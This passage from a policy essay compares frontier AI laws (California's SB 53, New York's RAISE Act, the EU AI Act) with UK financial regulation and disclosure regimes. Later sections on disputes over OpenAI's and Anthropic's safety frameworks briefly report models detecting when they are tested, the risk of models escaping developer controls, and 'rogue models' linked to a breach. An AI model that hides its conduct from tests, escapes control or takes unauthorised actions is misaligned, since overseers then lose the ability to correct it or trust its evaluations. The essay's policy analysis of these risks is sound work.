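Only the EU meets most of the conditions in law, through the AI Act's general safety duty and the Commission's powers to test models and order changes. The Code is more detailed than Schuett and colleagues thought wise for voluntary standards, though much of that detail concerns how a developer should reach and justify its decisions. Their argument also depends on whether the AI Office has the staff and skill to use the Commission's powers.

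## The case that publication itself does much of the work

Supporters of SB 53 can reject the comparison with the FSA. The FSA gave its findings on a bank to the bank's managers, not its depositors, whereas SB 53 makes a developer publish its framework for anyone to read. On this view, SB 53 resembles laws that make restaurants display hygiene grades or factories report the chemicals they release. Employees, journalists, rivals and customers would do most of the monitoring, and the state would need less expertise than Schuett and colleagues suppose. The argument applies better to California and New York than to the EU, where signatories of the Code publish at most summaries.

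The contrast with the FSA is real but easy to overstate. Northern Rock was a listed company whose published accounts showed how it funded itself, yet investors kept lending to it until August 2007. Anyone who relies on publication has to explain why outsiders would react sooner to a safety framework than investors did to those accounts.

### "Trust but verify"

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for advice on governing AI. The working group they led published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. The report endorses no particular bill but recommends an approach it calls "trust but verify", in which the state draws on developers' knowledge of their own models and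 independent people check the developers' claims.

Supporters of this view start with how little outsiders know about AI developers. They cite an index that scored 14 major developers in 2024 on how much information they disclosed. The average score was 47 percent for risks, 31 percent for measures to reduce those risks and 15 percent for the effects of models once in use.

The next example is tobacco. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public they emphasised uncertainty. After they lobbied against anything stronger, the first federal regulation, in 1966, required a single line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Litigation eventually exposed their internal evidence. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over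 the first 25 years.

Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI companies of the same motives. They conclude that earlier disclosure would have let people and legislators act sooner, but that disclosure alone is not enough, because companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available. They therefore also want outside evaluators and legal protection for independent researchers, because developers often threaten them with bans or lawsuits in their terms of service. They expect a "race to the top" if the public can see each company's safety measures and someone has verified them, because a company that falls behind will attract scrutiny.

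California's SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims, although the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. Legislators dropped the audits and took assessments of risk from internal use out of the public documents. The committee's account of the bill includes no protection for outside researchers.

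Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed, writing that the bill implements "trust but verify" through disclosure requirements. This changes the meaning of the phrase, because for Bommasani and colleagues a disclosure is a claim that somebody still has to check.

Anthropic argues that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. A legal duty to disclose does seem to remove any advantage in staying silent, but it protects safety programmes only if developers that disclose weak safeguards suffer for it. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since by its own account it already followed the practices the bill would require. It conceded that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and that regulators should be able to update the rules. The company has since recruited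 Cuéllar as its head of global affairs.

### From a published promise to a change in conduct

*Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes disclosure as an "action cycle". A firm publishes information, people understand it and change their choices, and the firm notices and responds in a way that serves the policy's purpose. If any of these steps fails, the disclosure achieves little.

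Suppose again that Northgate releases its model after 90 hours of testing by a single team. Anyone who compares its transparency report with its framework may notice that the second team is missing. Outsiders made this kind of comparison in the complaint over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Northgate could hide the gap by claiming that both teams took part, but the Attorney General could then sue over the false statement as well. Private lawsuits may also follow. Lawyer Lily Li told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that consumers could use companies' disclosures as evidence of deceptive trade practices under other statutes.

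Employees know things that no published document contains. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer who releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not violate any existing law, and that many whistleblower statutes protect only people who report violations of the law. SB 53 makes such a breach illegal. An engineer in a covered role who knows that testing stopped at 90 hours can now report a violation of the law, not just a departure from company policy. Employee reporting is probably the strongest part of the case, because it does not depend on what Northgate chooses to publish.

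If the story becomes public, customers may move to a rival and investors may worry about lawsuits. Managers may also act before any of this happens. Weil and colleagues cite research showing that some chemical companies began to reduce their toxic pollution once they had to disclose it, before the public and the press had responded. Northgate's managers might likewise finish the 200 hours to avoid explaining why they hadn't. Such an effect would be almost invisible, so the absence of news about it doesn't show whether it exists.

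The last step is imitation by other states. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for them, and New York copied much of it. But New York's governor signed the RAISE Act before SB 53 took effect, so the state could not yet have known whether SB 53 worked.

### Restaurants, hospitals and the sceptics

The best-known evidence for disclosure comes from Los Angeles County, which in 1998 began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became sensitive to hygiene and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illness. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), sales rose by 5.7 percent, or about $15,000 a year, at restaurants with an A and fell by 1 percent at those with a C. The Transparency Policy Project reports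 that the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58 percent at the start to 83 percent by 2003.

The effect on health is much less certain. Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and estimated that hospitalisations fell by 20 percent. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) expanded the hospital data, added illnesses that doctors must report, and concluded that the finding did not hold up. They point to the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which hit southern California, because illness falls when an outbreak subsides whether or not restaurants display grades. In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but reported that the decline was clear only relative to central and northern California and was statistically insignificant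 relative to the rest of southern California.

The grades seem to have changed how restaurants scored and where people ate, but may or may not have made anyone healthier. Even the changes in scores and dining depended on government inspectors, who visited the restaurants and decided the grades. The county had been grading restaurants before it required them to display the results, so publication strengthened an existing inspection system. SB 53 is more like a system in which restaurants write their own hygiene standards and report on their own kitchens.

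Weil and colleagues cite research suggesting that hospitals required to disclose some aspects of patient safety may neglect the others or discourage high-risk patients. Suppose a hospital treats 95 ordinary patients, of whom 2 percent die, and five gravely ill ones, of whom 40 percent die. Its published death rate will be 3.9 percent. If it turns the five away, the rate falls to 2 percent, even though no one's care has improved. A developer that publishes its results on pathogens but not on its internal use of models has a similar reason to move its best people to the pathogen tests.

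Some scholars would abandon mandated disclosure altogether. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, survey its use in consumer protection, lending, medical consent, contracts and constitutional rights, and find that it has failed to inform people or improve their decisions. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". An essay in The Regulatory Review replies that abandoning disclosure would be premature, and that minimum standards also have drawbacks, such as discouraging new competitors.

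The sceptics' evidence is mainly about documents that ordinary people are supposed to read before they sign or buy something. A safety framework can be effective with far fewer readers. Twenty specialists who understand it, one of whom writes for a newspaper, may be enough to embarrass a company. Pollution reports worried chemical executives without needing millions of readers. The sceptics' evidence is therefore a weaker objection to SB 53 than it first appears. Researchers who think disclosure can succeed raise a more serious difficulty.

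### Whether AI meets the conditions

In *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (2006), Weil, Fung and colleagues examined eight major American disclosure systems. They argue that such a system works only when the information becomes part of the everyday decisions of both the people who use it and the firms that disclose it. In a 2013 article, Weil and colleagues add that governments should choose another tool when nobody agrees on how to measure the risk, when the risk is hard to communicate clearly, or when agencies lack the capacity to design or oversee the system. Frontier AI in California has at least the first and third of these problems. If these researchers are right, disclosure cannot make up for a weak agency, because it needs a competent agency to design and oversee it.

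Fung, Graham and Weil define the disclosures they study as "standardized, comparable, and disaggregated", in a passage quoted in *The Efficacy of Information Policy*. A diner, for example, can compare a restaurant graded A with one graded C. SB 53 gives developers ten topics to cover but no common format or unit, so a reader cannot easily rank Northgate's 200 hours against a rival's "such testing as it considers appropriate". The Assembly committee warned that the documents developers already publish about their models vary so widely in detail that some models can falsely appear safer than others. Even a test score means little by itself. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that companies relying on such scores to show compliance also disclose how hard the questions were, who wrote them and whether they had appeared in the model's training data. It describes transparency as a weak instrument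 but a precondition for stronger ones.

Diners eat the food they buy, so they have their own reason to care whether it is safe. A company that buys access to Northgate's model wants a capable model, and if somebody uses that model to make a pathogen, most of the victims will be people who never bought anything from Northgate. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society. Customers and investors will probably punish a developer for a scandal or an expensive lawsuit, but they have little reason of their own to punish it for setting a danger threshold slightly too high. In this respect publication is a poor substitute for a regulator, who is supposed to protect people with no connection to the developer.

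Developers can also redact what they publish. In its framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI promised to publish test results and safeguards but reserved the right to redact or summarise them to protect intellectual property or safety. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a full account of how testers obtained instructions for a pathogen would help others do the same. But the Assembly committee's account of SB 53 describes no routine official check on whether a developer's redactions are necessary. The public will not see individual incident reports either, only an annual summary from the Office of Emergency Services, starting in 2027, which must not identify the developers.

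Other facts never appear in a document that outsiders could read. Outsiders can see when a model came out and whether a report accompanied it, but not how many hours a team worked, how well the company guards its unreleased weights or what its models do inside its own offices. The public learns those facts only if an employee or an outside tester is willing to talk. Sometimes the developer itself does not know the truth. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, so an honest report might still understate what a model would do in use.

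Publication can nevertheless save a state considerable work. Outsiders can find contradictions between published documents at no cost to the taxpayer, and the risk of exposure probably deters the crudest lies. A state that relied on outsiders would not need a large staff to read every framework. It would still need people who can investigate what the documents leave out, and somebody with the authority to reject a threshold that is public and honest but too high. Critics can attack such a threshold in print, but in California the developer may disagree with them. Even where the law supports the critics, somebody has to enforce it. If an engineer reports that Northgate stopped at 90 hours, somebody must still obtain the test records, understand them and take the company to court.

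## Whether principles or supervision failed, and when principles-based regulation works

The FSA's failure counts against publish-and-follow laws only if it happened for a reason that also applies to them. Many critics blame principles-based regulation itself, because a vague principle lets a firm do as little as possible and gives a timid official an excuse not to object. Black argues instead that the FSA had a demanding way of applying its principles but did not use it to check whether banks were sound. Others point out that US regulators had more detailed rules and failed in the same crisis, and conclude that the choice between principles and detailed rules explains very little.

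These explanations lead to different predictions. If principles cause laxity, the FSA should have been laxest where it relied on them most, and countries with detailed rules should have fared better in the crisis. If Black is right, the FSA should have been strict wherever it tested firms against a principle and lax where it did not. If the form of the rules hardly matters, regulators that supervised badly should have failed whether their rules were broad or detailed.

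Principles could plausibly fail because they are harder to enforce than detailed rules. An inspector can point to a rule that sets the size of a factory's fire doors, but if she thinks the factory lacks "a safe system of work", she has to win an argument about what those words mean. Black cites research showing that detailed rules work better than principles on firms that do not want to comply. She also notes that the association of American state insurance regulators blamed the savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among mortgage lenders in the 1980s, on a move to principles. But the pattern inside the FSA was almost the reverse of what this explanation predicts.

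### Treating Customers Fairly

While the FSA was neglecting Northern Rock, it was running its Treating Customers Fairly programme, which was based on Principle 6 alone. The programme applied only to retail customers, so it did not cover banks' dealings with other financial institutions.

When the FSA published its first progress report in 2002, it did little more than encourage firms to think about fairness. It later required them to run formal programmes, which they had to begin carrying out by the end of March 2007 (Black 2007, *Principles based regulation*). A firm had to decide what fair treatment meant in its own business, find where it fell short, write a plan to close the gaps, carry it out and monitor the results. An AI developer does much the same when it writes a safety framework.

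The FSA, however, also judged the results against six outcomes of its own. For example, advice had to suit the customer's circumstances, products had to perform as the firm had led people to expect, and customers had to be able to switch, claim or complain without unreasonable obstacles. The FSA wrote no new rules for any of this, but it required firms to produce data showing that they achieved these outcomes and to send mystery shoppers to test their own sales staff. Firms also had to show that they considered customers' interests at every stage, including product design, which regulators had mostly ignored until then.

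The FSA also rejected customer surveys, which firms wanted to use to prove that their products were suitable. It replied that people often cannot judge a complicated financial product, so they may be satisfied with one that is wrong for them. Northern Rock's supervisors failed to challenge the bank's reasoning in this way.

The FSA was thus highly intrusive in an area where it relied on a one-sentence principle, but deferred to banks about their soundness, even though their capital was subject to detailed rules throughout. Because the same institution did both in the same years and under the same statute, this is the best evidence against the view that principles cause laxity. Banks escaped such scrutiny largely for political and commercial reasons.

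Black also gives an organisational reason. One part of the FSA wrote the Principles while another built the risk-scoring system, and nobody properly connected the two. Supervisors scored a bank on the danger it posed to the FSA's statutory objectives. Officials considered the Principles only later, when deciding whether to punish a firm. The scoring system therefore did not require anyone to ask whether Northern Rock was meeting Principle 4, on adequate financial resources. Black concludes that the FSA's problem was arguably that it was "not principles based enough".

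She also cites the growing share of enforcement cases that rested on principles alone. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the FSA was cutting its rules at the time. A regulator with fewer rules will tend to bring a larger share of its cases under principles even if it is no stricter than before.

A 2005 case shows that the FSA could use principles against a large bank when the bank's trading disrupted markets. Five Citigroup traders in London used a computer program to sell €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, and then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. No rule prohibited this, because nobody had imagined it. The FSA still fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profit, for failing to act with due care and to control its risks. But the FSA did not use principles in the same way to question how banks funded their lending.

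Black's explanation still has weaknesses. Treating Customers Fairly was intrusive, but that does not show it worked. In 2008 Black said it was too early to know whether the programme would reduce mis-selling, and in 2010 the new government criticised the FSA for paying too little attention to retail customers. The programme may even have added to the neglect of banks' soundness. The FSA division responsible for major retail groups lost about 20 staff between 2004 and 2008, although it had to handle Treating Customers Fairly and the new international capital standard on top of its ordinary supervision.

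The explanation also risks being true by definition. If "principles-based" refers only to regimes in which officials question firms closely, no principles-based regime can fail through lax supervision. Black avoids this by separating what is in the rulebook from what officials do. Her evidence supports the claim that a regulator can be strict with principles if it wants to be, but it does not show that a regulator with principles is as likely to be strict as one with rules.

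### Detailed rules in the same crisis

The law professor Cristie Ford points out in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (2010) that the United States, with its more detailed rules, fared no better than Britain. She also notes that much of the damage came from complicated securities that banks sold privately, outside the rules for public markets, and from institutions that nobody supervised as banks. The choice between rules and principles made no difference to that part of the crisis, because regulators were applying neither.

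Ford is an advocate of principles-based regulation. She had written a research report for the expert panel that recommended a more principles-based approach for Canada, and her article sets out to restate the case for it. But her main American example does not fit her argument neatly. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, began to let the largest investment banks set their capital using their own risk models. The SEC eventually had seven people, and no director, to oversee five of these banks. The staff completed no inspections in the 18 months before one of the banks, Bear Stearns, collapsed.

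The United States is known for detailed rules, but in this case the SEC had replaced a fixed calculation with the banks' own judgment and then hardly checked that judgment. The failure therefore does little to show that principles-based regulation was not to blame. It is a warning about any regime, including SB 53, that lets firms assess their own risks without close supervision.

The SEC's failure to catch Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, better supports the view that it matters little whether regulators use principles or detailed rules, because fraud is illegal under both. According to the SEC's own investigation, inexperienced staff carried out poor examinations, did not verify what Madoff told them and did not follow up on warning signs.

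Canada is harder to reconcile with the view that the form of regulation is unimportant. Its banks came through the autumn of 2008 better than most, and many people credit strict capital requirements, including a low limit on a bank's assets relative to its capital. If a rule limits a bank's assets to 20 times its capital, an official can check compliance by dividing one number by the other, without understanding the bank's models. The limit therefore gives some protection even when supervision is mediocre. But Canadian banks tended to hold more capital than the rules required, so their own caution may deserve part of the credit.

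A simple rule also has to address the right danger. Rules on capital could not save Northern Rock, which failed because lenders stopped lending to it.

Poor supervision thus explains more of the FSA's failure than its principles do, but it does more harm under a principle than under a fixed limit. A bank's managers and auditors know when it has crossed a fixed limit even if no supervisor checks, whereas managers can go on believing that its resources are "adequate" if nobody checks whether they are. Ford similarly thinks the lack of oversight in the SEC's programme did more damage because the SEC had left so much of the detail to the banks. The danger is greater under publish-and-follow laws, which leave even more to the firm and, in California, provide less supervision.

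### Black's seven paradoxes

In her 2008 article, Black tried to explain why principles produce such different results in different hands. She described seven paradoxes, in each of which principles can bring about both a benefit and its opposite. Four of them mainly concern how people inside and outside a firm understand a principle:

- Interpretation. A general principle can acquire a very specific meaning that nobody writes down. London's junior stock market, AIM, had no written rule on how many of a company's shares had to be available to the public, but the exchange expected at least 10 percent. Insiders knew this, while a newcomer might not.
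- Communication. Principles use plain language, but regulators then explain them at such length that nobody is sure what counts. Compliance staff searched every FSA speech on Treating Customers Fairly for hints of a change in policy.
- Internal management. Principles give a firm's compliance staff more influence if they are already strong, and overwhelm them if they are weak. In one survey, 30 percent of financial institutions said that their boards' incomplete acceptance or understanding of compliance was a significant obstacle.
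- Ethics. Principles ask managers to consider what is right, but uncertainty about their meaning encourages managers to treat a breach as one more business risk. They may then ask whether they are likely to get away with it.

The other three, on compliance, enforcement and trust, matter most for AI.

#### Compliance

Firms often comply with a principle in much the same way, even though it leaves each of them free to choose how, partly because of the caution that Schwarcz described. Black adds that advisers spread the same methods from firm to firm. A fairly small group of consultants sold systems for Treating Customers Fairly, and she heard of financial institutions competing to buy the latest and most expensive ones.

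If AI developers hire the same few law firms and outside testers, their frameworks could also converge. That would make the frameworks easier to compare, but it would reduce the variety regulators hope to learn from. Regulators might also assume that a method has been shown to work because many developers use it.

#### Enforcement

Officials have to punish some breaches of principle, or firms will stop taking the principles seriously. But if officials punish every misjudgment, firms will demand detailed rules.

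Political support largely determines which of these errors a regulator makes. In the 1990s the FSA's predecessor ordered firms to review pensions they had sold to unsuitable customers. It relied on broad suitability requirements, though it had not acted against the practice for years. Firms complained that it was changing the standard after the event, but it had the determination and political backing to insist. A regulator without such backing may fall into what the law professor Christine Parker calls the "compliance trap". If it acts firmly, firms contest its authority and politicians fail to defend it, so it learns to avoid conflict.

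Under the FSA, overly strict enforcement threatened to turn principles into rules. Heavy enforcement of a publish-and-follow law like California's would probably have the opposite effect, because a developer that fears it has reason to keep its own framework vague. The framework's rules could then become weak principles.

#### Trust

Black considers trust the most important of the seven. Officials must believe that firms are trying to achieve the purpose of a principle, and firms must believe that officials will apply it predictably. Principles can help build this trust, but she thinks they hardly work unless some already exists.

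This seems to conflict with the history of the FSA, which trusted banks too much. Ford's remedy is "healthy skepticism" about industry. The two positions are compatible if they concern different kinds of trust. A firm needs to trust that an official will not punish it for admitting an honest mistake, because otherwise it will hide its mistakes. The official needs to trust that the firm is disclosing the relevant facts. Neither requires the official to assume that the firm's managers have judged a risk correctly. The FSA did trust managers' judgment, and it withdrew much of that trust after the crisis.

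If Northgate, the imaginary developer, tells an official that one of its testing teams missed a serious fault, it shows the first kind of trust. The official can respond constructively and still not believe that the next test will be good enough.

### Conditions for success

The work of Black and Ford suggests six conditions under which principles-based regulation can succeed:

1. The law contains a public standard against which officials can judge a firm's choices. Without one, as Black observes, an official who sees a bad outcome but no breach of a detailed rule has no basis for enforcement.
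2. The regulator has enough staff, reliable information, the skill to analyse it independently, and the confidence to disagree with the firm. Ford treats these as four separate lessons of the crisis.
3. Enforcement is predictable and has political support.
4. Officials and firms have a shared understanding of what the standard means, which they develop through regular contact.
5. Firms have strong compliance departments and want to do more than the minimum.
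6. Simple, fixed rules cover the matters where a regulator can identify a reliable measure of safety.

Ford would add that regulators should be more independent of the industry and come from more varied backgrounds, because she thinks regulators and bankers had come to think alike. This is partly a way to meet the second condition.

The SEC's programme and Canada's capital rules fit the list well, but they cannot be used to test it, because Ford drew on both to reach her conclusions. Other regimes offer more independent evidence, though little of it measures results.

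Australia's experience suggests that supervision can become stricter without new law. According to Black, the country's financial regulator, APRA, toughened its supervision after the insurer HIH collapsed in 2001, even though the legislature had not changed the statute. This does not show whether the change made Australian institutions safer.

British Columbia provides evidence on the advantages of leaving detail to firms. In 2003 its securities commission compared existing rules on how brokers supervise clients' accounts with its proposed principles. The rules required daily and monthly reviews of individual transactions. The four firms studied said that these reviews were poor at detecting abuses that appeared only as a pattern over time, and that each firm had already built its own system to look for such patterns. The commission predicted that its principles would protect investors better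 and cost less. But the four firms were hardly impartial, since they stood to save money, and nobody could fully test the prediction because the new statute never came into force.

AIM shows that a shared understanding is not enough. Every company on the market had to retain an approved adviser to guide it on the exchange's general rules. Companies, advisers and the exchange came to agree closely on what good conduct was. Yet in 2007 Roel Campos, an SEC commissioner, complained that 30 percent of the companies that listed there were gone within a year, and compared the market to a casino. He later said that journalists had taken the comparison out of context. Even if his figure was right, some of those companies may have left for good reasons. But people who deal with one another constantly can agree on a low standard as easily as on a high one, so the fourth condition is dangerous without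 the second.

The list is therefore a reasonable summary of what went wrong in several failures, but it has not been tested as a guide to making regulation work. The six conditions are also hard to meet, and a regime that met them all would probably do well with almost any kind of norm.

### Whether AI suits this kind of regulation

The conditions concern institutions. A separate question is whether the problem itself suits a regime that leaves the detail to firms. Coglianese and Lazer's criterion, that outputs are hard to monitor, points towards such a regime for AI. Ford cites two further tests from other legal scholars.

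Louis Kaplow's test for choosing between a rule and a standard is how often the regulated conduct occurs. Writing a good rule takes a lot of work, which is worthwhile when thousands of people will do the same thing every day, as drivers do. When the conduct is rare, it takes less work to set a general standard and judge each case. Frontier model releases are clearly rare, since a handful of companies release a few models a year. An expert could spend weeks judging each release, which would be impossible for every car journey.

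Clayton Gillette's test is whether lawmakers can tell people about a rule, describe the bad conduct precisely and recognise it when it happens. Telling people about the rule is easy with so few developers, but the other two parts depend on the subject. A precise deadline for incident reports makes sense because a legislature can describe a late report and an official can recognise one. Neither can yet describe exactly how capable a model has to be before releasing it becomes reckless. Both tests therefore support the mixture in SB 53, which is precise about reporting and general about danger.

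Both also assume that somebody will eventually judge the individual case. Kaplow argues for standards on the ground that judging a few cases costs less than writing a rule for them. If no official ever judges whether a developer's precautions were adequate, the state saves the cost of writing the rule but never gets the judgment that was supposed to replace it. In California, the Attorney General can judge only whether the developer followed its own framework and told the truth.

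### How the AI laws compare

| Condition | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public standard for judging a firm's choices | Not met | Not met | Met by the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk |
| Capable and sceptical regulator | No power to inspect; expertise unknown | New office with limited powers; expertise unknown | Strong powers; expertise unknown |
| Predictable enforcement with political support | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
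| Shared understanding through regular contact | No body has this task | Possible through DIGIT | Begun through the Code of Practice |
| Strong internal compliance at firms | Unknown; the law requires a description of it | Unknown; the law requires a detailed description | Unknown; the AI Office can ask for evidence |
| Fixed rules where safety is measurable | Only for reporting and publication | Only for reporting, publication and registration | For reporting and some steps of risk assessment |

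California meets none of the six conditions in full, but SB 53 may still be useful. The conditions are for a regime that aims to make firms meet a public standard of safety, whereas SB 53 has the smaller aim of making developers keep promises that they can change. An enforcer needs less expertise for that, especially when the promise is precise.

Courts will also have more influence in the two American states than they had over the FSA, which is why Black warns that Britain's experience may not transfer easily. American judges may be less patient with vague norms. Ford recounts that Montana once required drivers to travel at a "reasonable and prudent" speed, but repealed the requirement in 1999 after the state's Supreme Court found it unconstitutionally vague. A duty to apply "appropriate" safeguards to an AI model is a much less familiar principle in law, so a court might reject it too.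 A developer would have less reason to complain of vagueness if it had chosen the word itself, though a court might still find that the word committed it to very little.

The last condition is the hardest for any government to meet. AI has no equivalent of the ratio between a bank's assets and its capital. Training compute is easy to quantify, but it does not show whether a model's safeguards work. A legislature could require a minimum number of hours of outside testing, which an official could check without understanding the tests. Developers might then treat the minimum as sufficient, as firms often do with rules. The requirement would still be a useful precaution where officials are too few or too inexperienced to judge the quality of the tests.

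The EU's higher score deserves some caution, because the FSA would also have scored well in 2006. It had eleven Principles, extensive powers, detailed capital rules and regular contact with the largest banks. Ford cites a Financial Times report that crisis exercises at the FSA in 2004 had even identified the threat that Northern Rock posed to the financial system. The main weakness, which did not show in the statute or the handbook, was that supervisors did not challenge a strategy that a bank's board had properly approved. For the AI Office, the most informative evidence would be a case in which its officials made a developer change a decision that the developer had reached by following its own framework exactly.

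## Whether a standard that the developer writes can bind the developer

Under SB 53, officials only have to hold a developer to its own framework, but even this may be difficult. A developer accused of breaking a clause can argue that the clause meant something else. It can also amend the clause or avoid writing a demanding one. The first public dispute under the law began within six weeks of the law taking effect and was about the meaning of a few words.

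### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software, in early February 2026. The company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in this area, according to its safety report on the model, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI was not certain that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds in all three sets of tests that the company uses as warning signs.

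A High rating in cybersecurity brings several requirements, including "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, and internal deployment means use inside OpenAI. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by not applying these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

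OpenAI denied this. It had already written in the system card that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it meant the safeguards to apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

The text gives some support to both readings. Against OpenAI's reading, the disputed requirement contains no condition about autonomy. The framework also has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which already requires a report on misalignment safeguards if such a model is High in any tracked area, so the cybersecurity requirement would add little if OpenAI's reading were right. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. In OpenAI's favour, the neighbouring column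 describes the risks that the safeguards address, and its only sentence about a model escaping OpenAI's controls begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The entry for biological and chemical weapons has no misalignment requirement, which suggests that the drafters wrote the cybersecurity requirement with this kind of escape in mind.

The Midas Project's reading is the more natural one, because readers expect a condition to appear in the requirement it limits. But the phrase OpenAI relies on had been in the framework since April 2025, so OpenAI did not invent its reading after the event.

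If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, it would still have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no robust tests for this. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of computer tasks, and on its own experts' judgment. The other evidence in the system card is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that its tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But Irregular, an outside security firm, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

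OpenAI treated similar doubts in opposite ways. It could not rule out High cyber capability, so it applied the safeguards against misuse. It had no robust way to rule out long-range autonomy either, but it did not apply the safeguards against misalignment. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to judge capabilities on the "totality of available evidence". The framework has no general rule for what to do when that evidence is poor, so a court might find that both choices complied.

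OpenAI also had a way to meet the requirement as the Midas Project read it, because the framework lets the company argue in a formal Safeguards Report that a model is safe because it cannot act autonomously. The system card summarises a Safeguards Report on misuse but mentions none on internal deployment. In the card, OpenAI also concedes that its monitoring of internal use, which was not in real time, would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. So part of OpenAI's difficulty was that it had not made its case in the form its own framework prescribed.

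The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny to Nolan that it was investigating, and no public ruling on the clause has followed. When the state sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach, the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited unfair competition and public nuisance law, not SB 53. OpenAI had promised to make its meaning clearer in later versions of the framework. By September, it accepted in *Path to Astra* that the risk of a model taking unauthorised actions arises during internal development as well as after release. The Hugging Face breach probably did more to change OpenAI's position than the earlier complaint.

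#### Later complaints

Two further disputes followed in 2026. In July, critics argued that the models behind the Hugging Face breach had reached the Critical level, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that a plain reading of the framework supported this, and OpenAI did not answer the question directly. The definition of Critical depends on phrases such as "hardened targets", which experts could reasonably interpret differently. Even at the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development only until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI also writes.

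The other dispute concerns the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 and said it wrote to meet "specific regulatory obligations". Under this framework, OpenAI is to place each new model in a tier from one to three for each of four risks, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. The EU's Code of Practice specifies the same four risks. The Midas Project looked for these tiers in the system cards for the preview of GPT-5.6, for GPT-5.6 itself and for GPT-6 Astra, and found none. OpenAI replied that it complies with the law, that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices match what regulators require.

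This complaint should be easier to decide than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, says OpenAI committed to publishing the risk assessments, including those for loss of control. If so, anyone can check whether they exist. But if OpenAI committed only to assigning tiers, it may have assigned them privately, and an outsider cannot tell.

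### The freedom to amend

Clear wording is of limited use if the developer can replace it. The most prominent example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which defined levels of capability and the protections each would need. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise.

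Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive made the same point to TIME, and a board member wrote that the new system allows more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

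This argument has some merit for a single company. If Northgate paused for six months and its two rivals did not, the public would still face the risks from the rivals' models, and Northgate would have less influence over how the industry behaves. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the developer's business, and competition is a large part of why it would. A developer that withdraws its promise because of competition was bound only while the promise was easy to keep. Anthropic's change is also the most direct evidence so far for the pessimists' claim that competition leads developers to promise less, because the company gave competition as a reason.

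Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is weaker in some respects, but it provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review of those reports. Broadly, Anthropic now commits to disclosing more about its decisions while leaving itself more freedom in making them.

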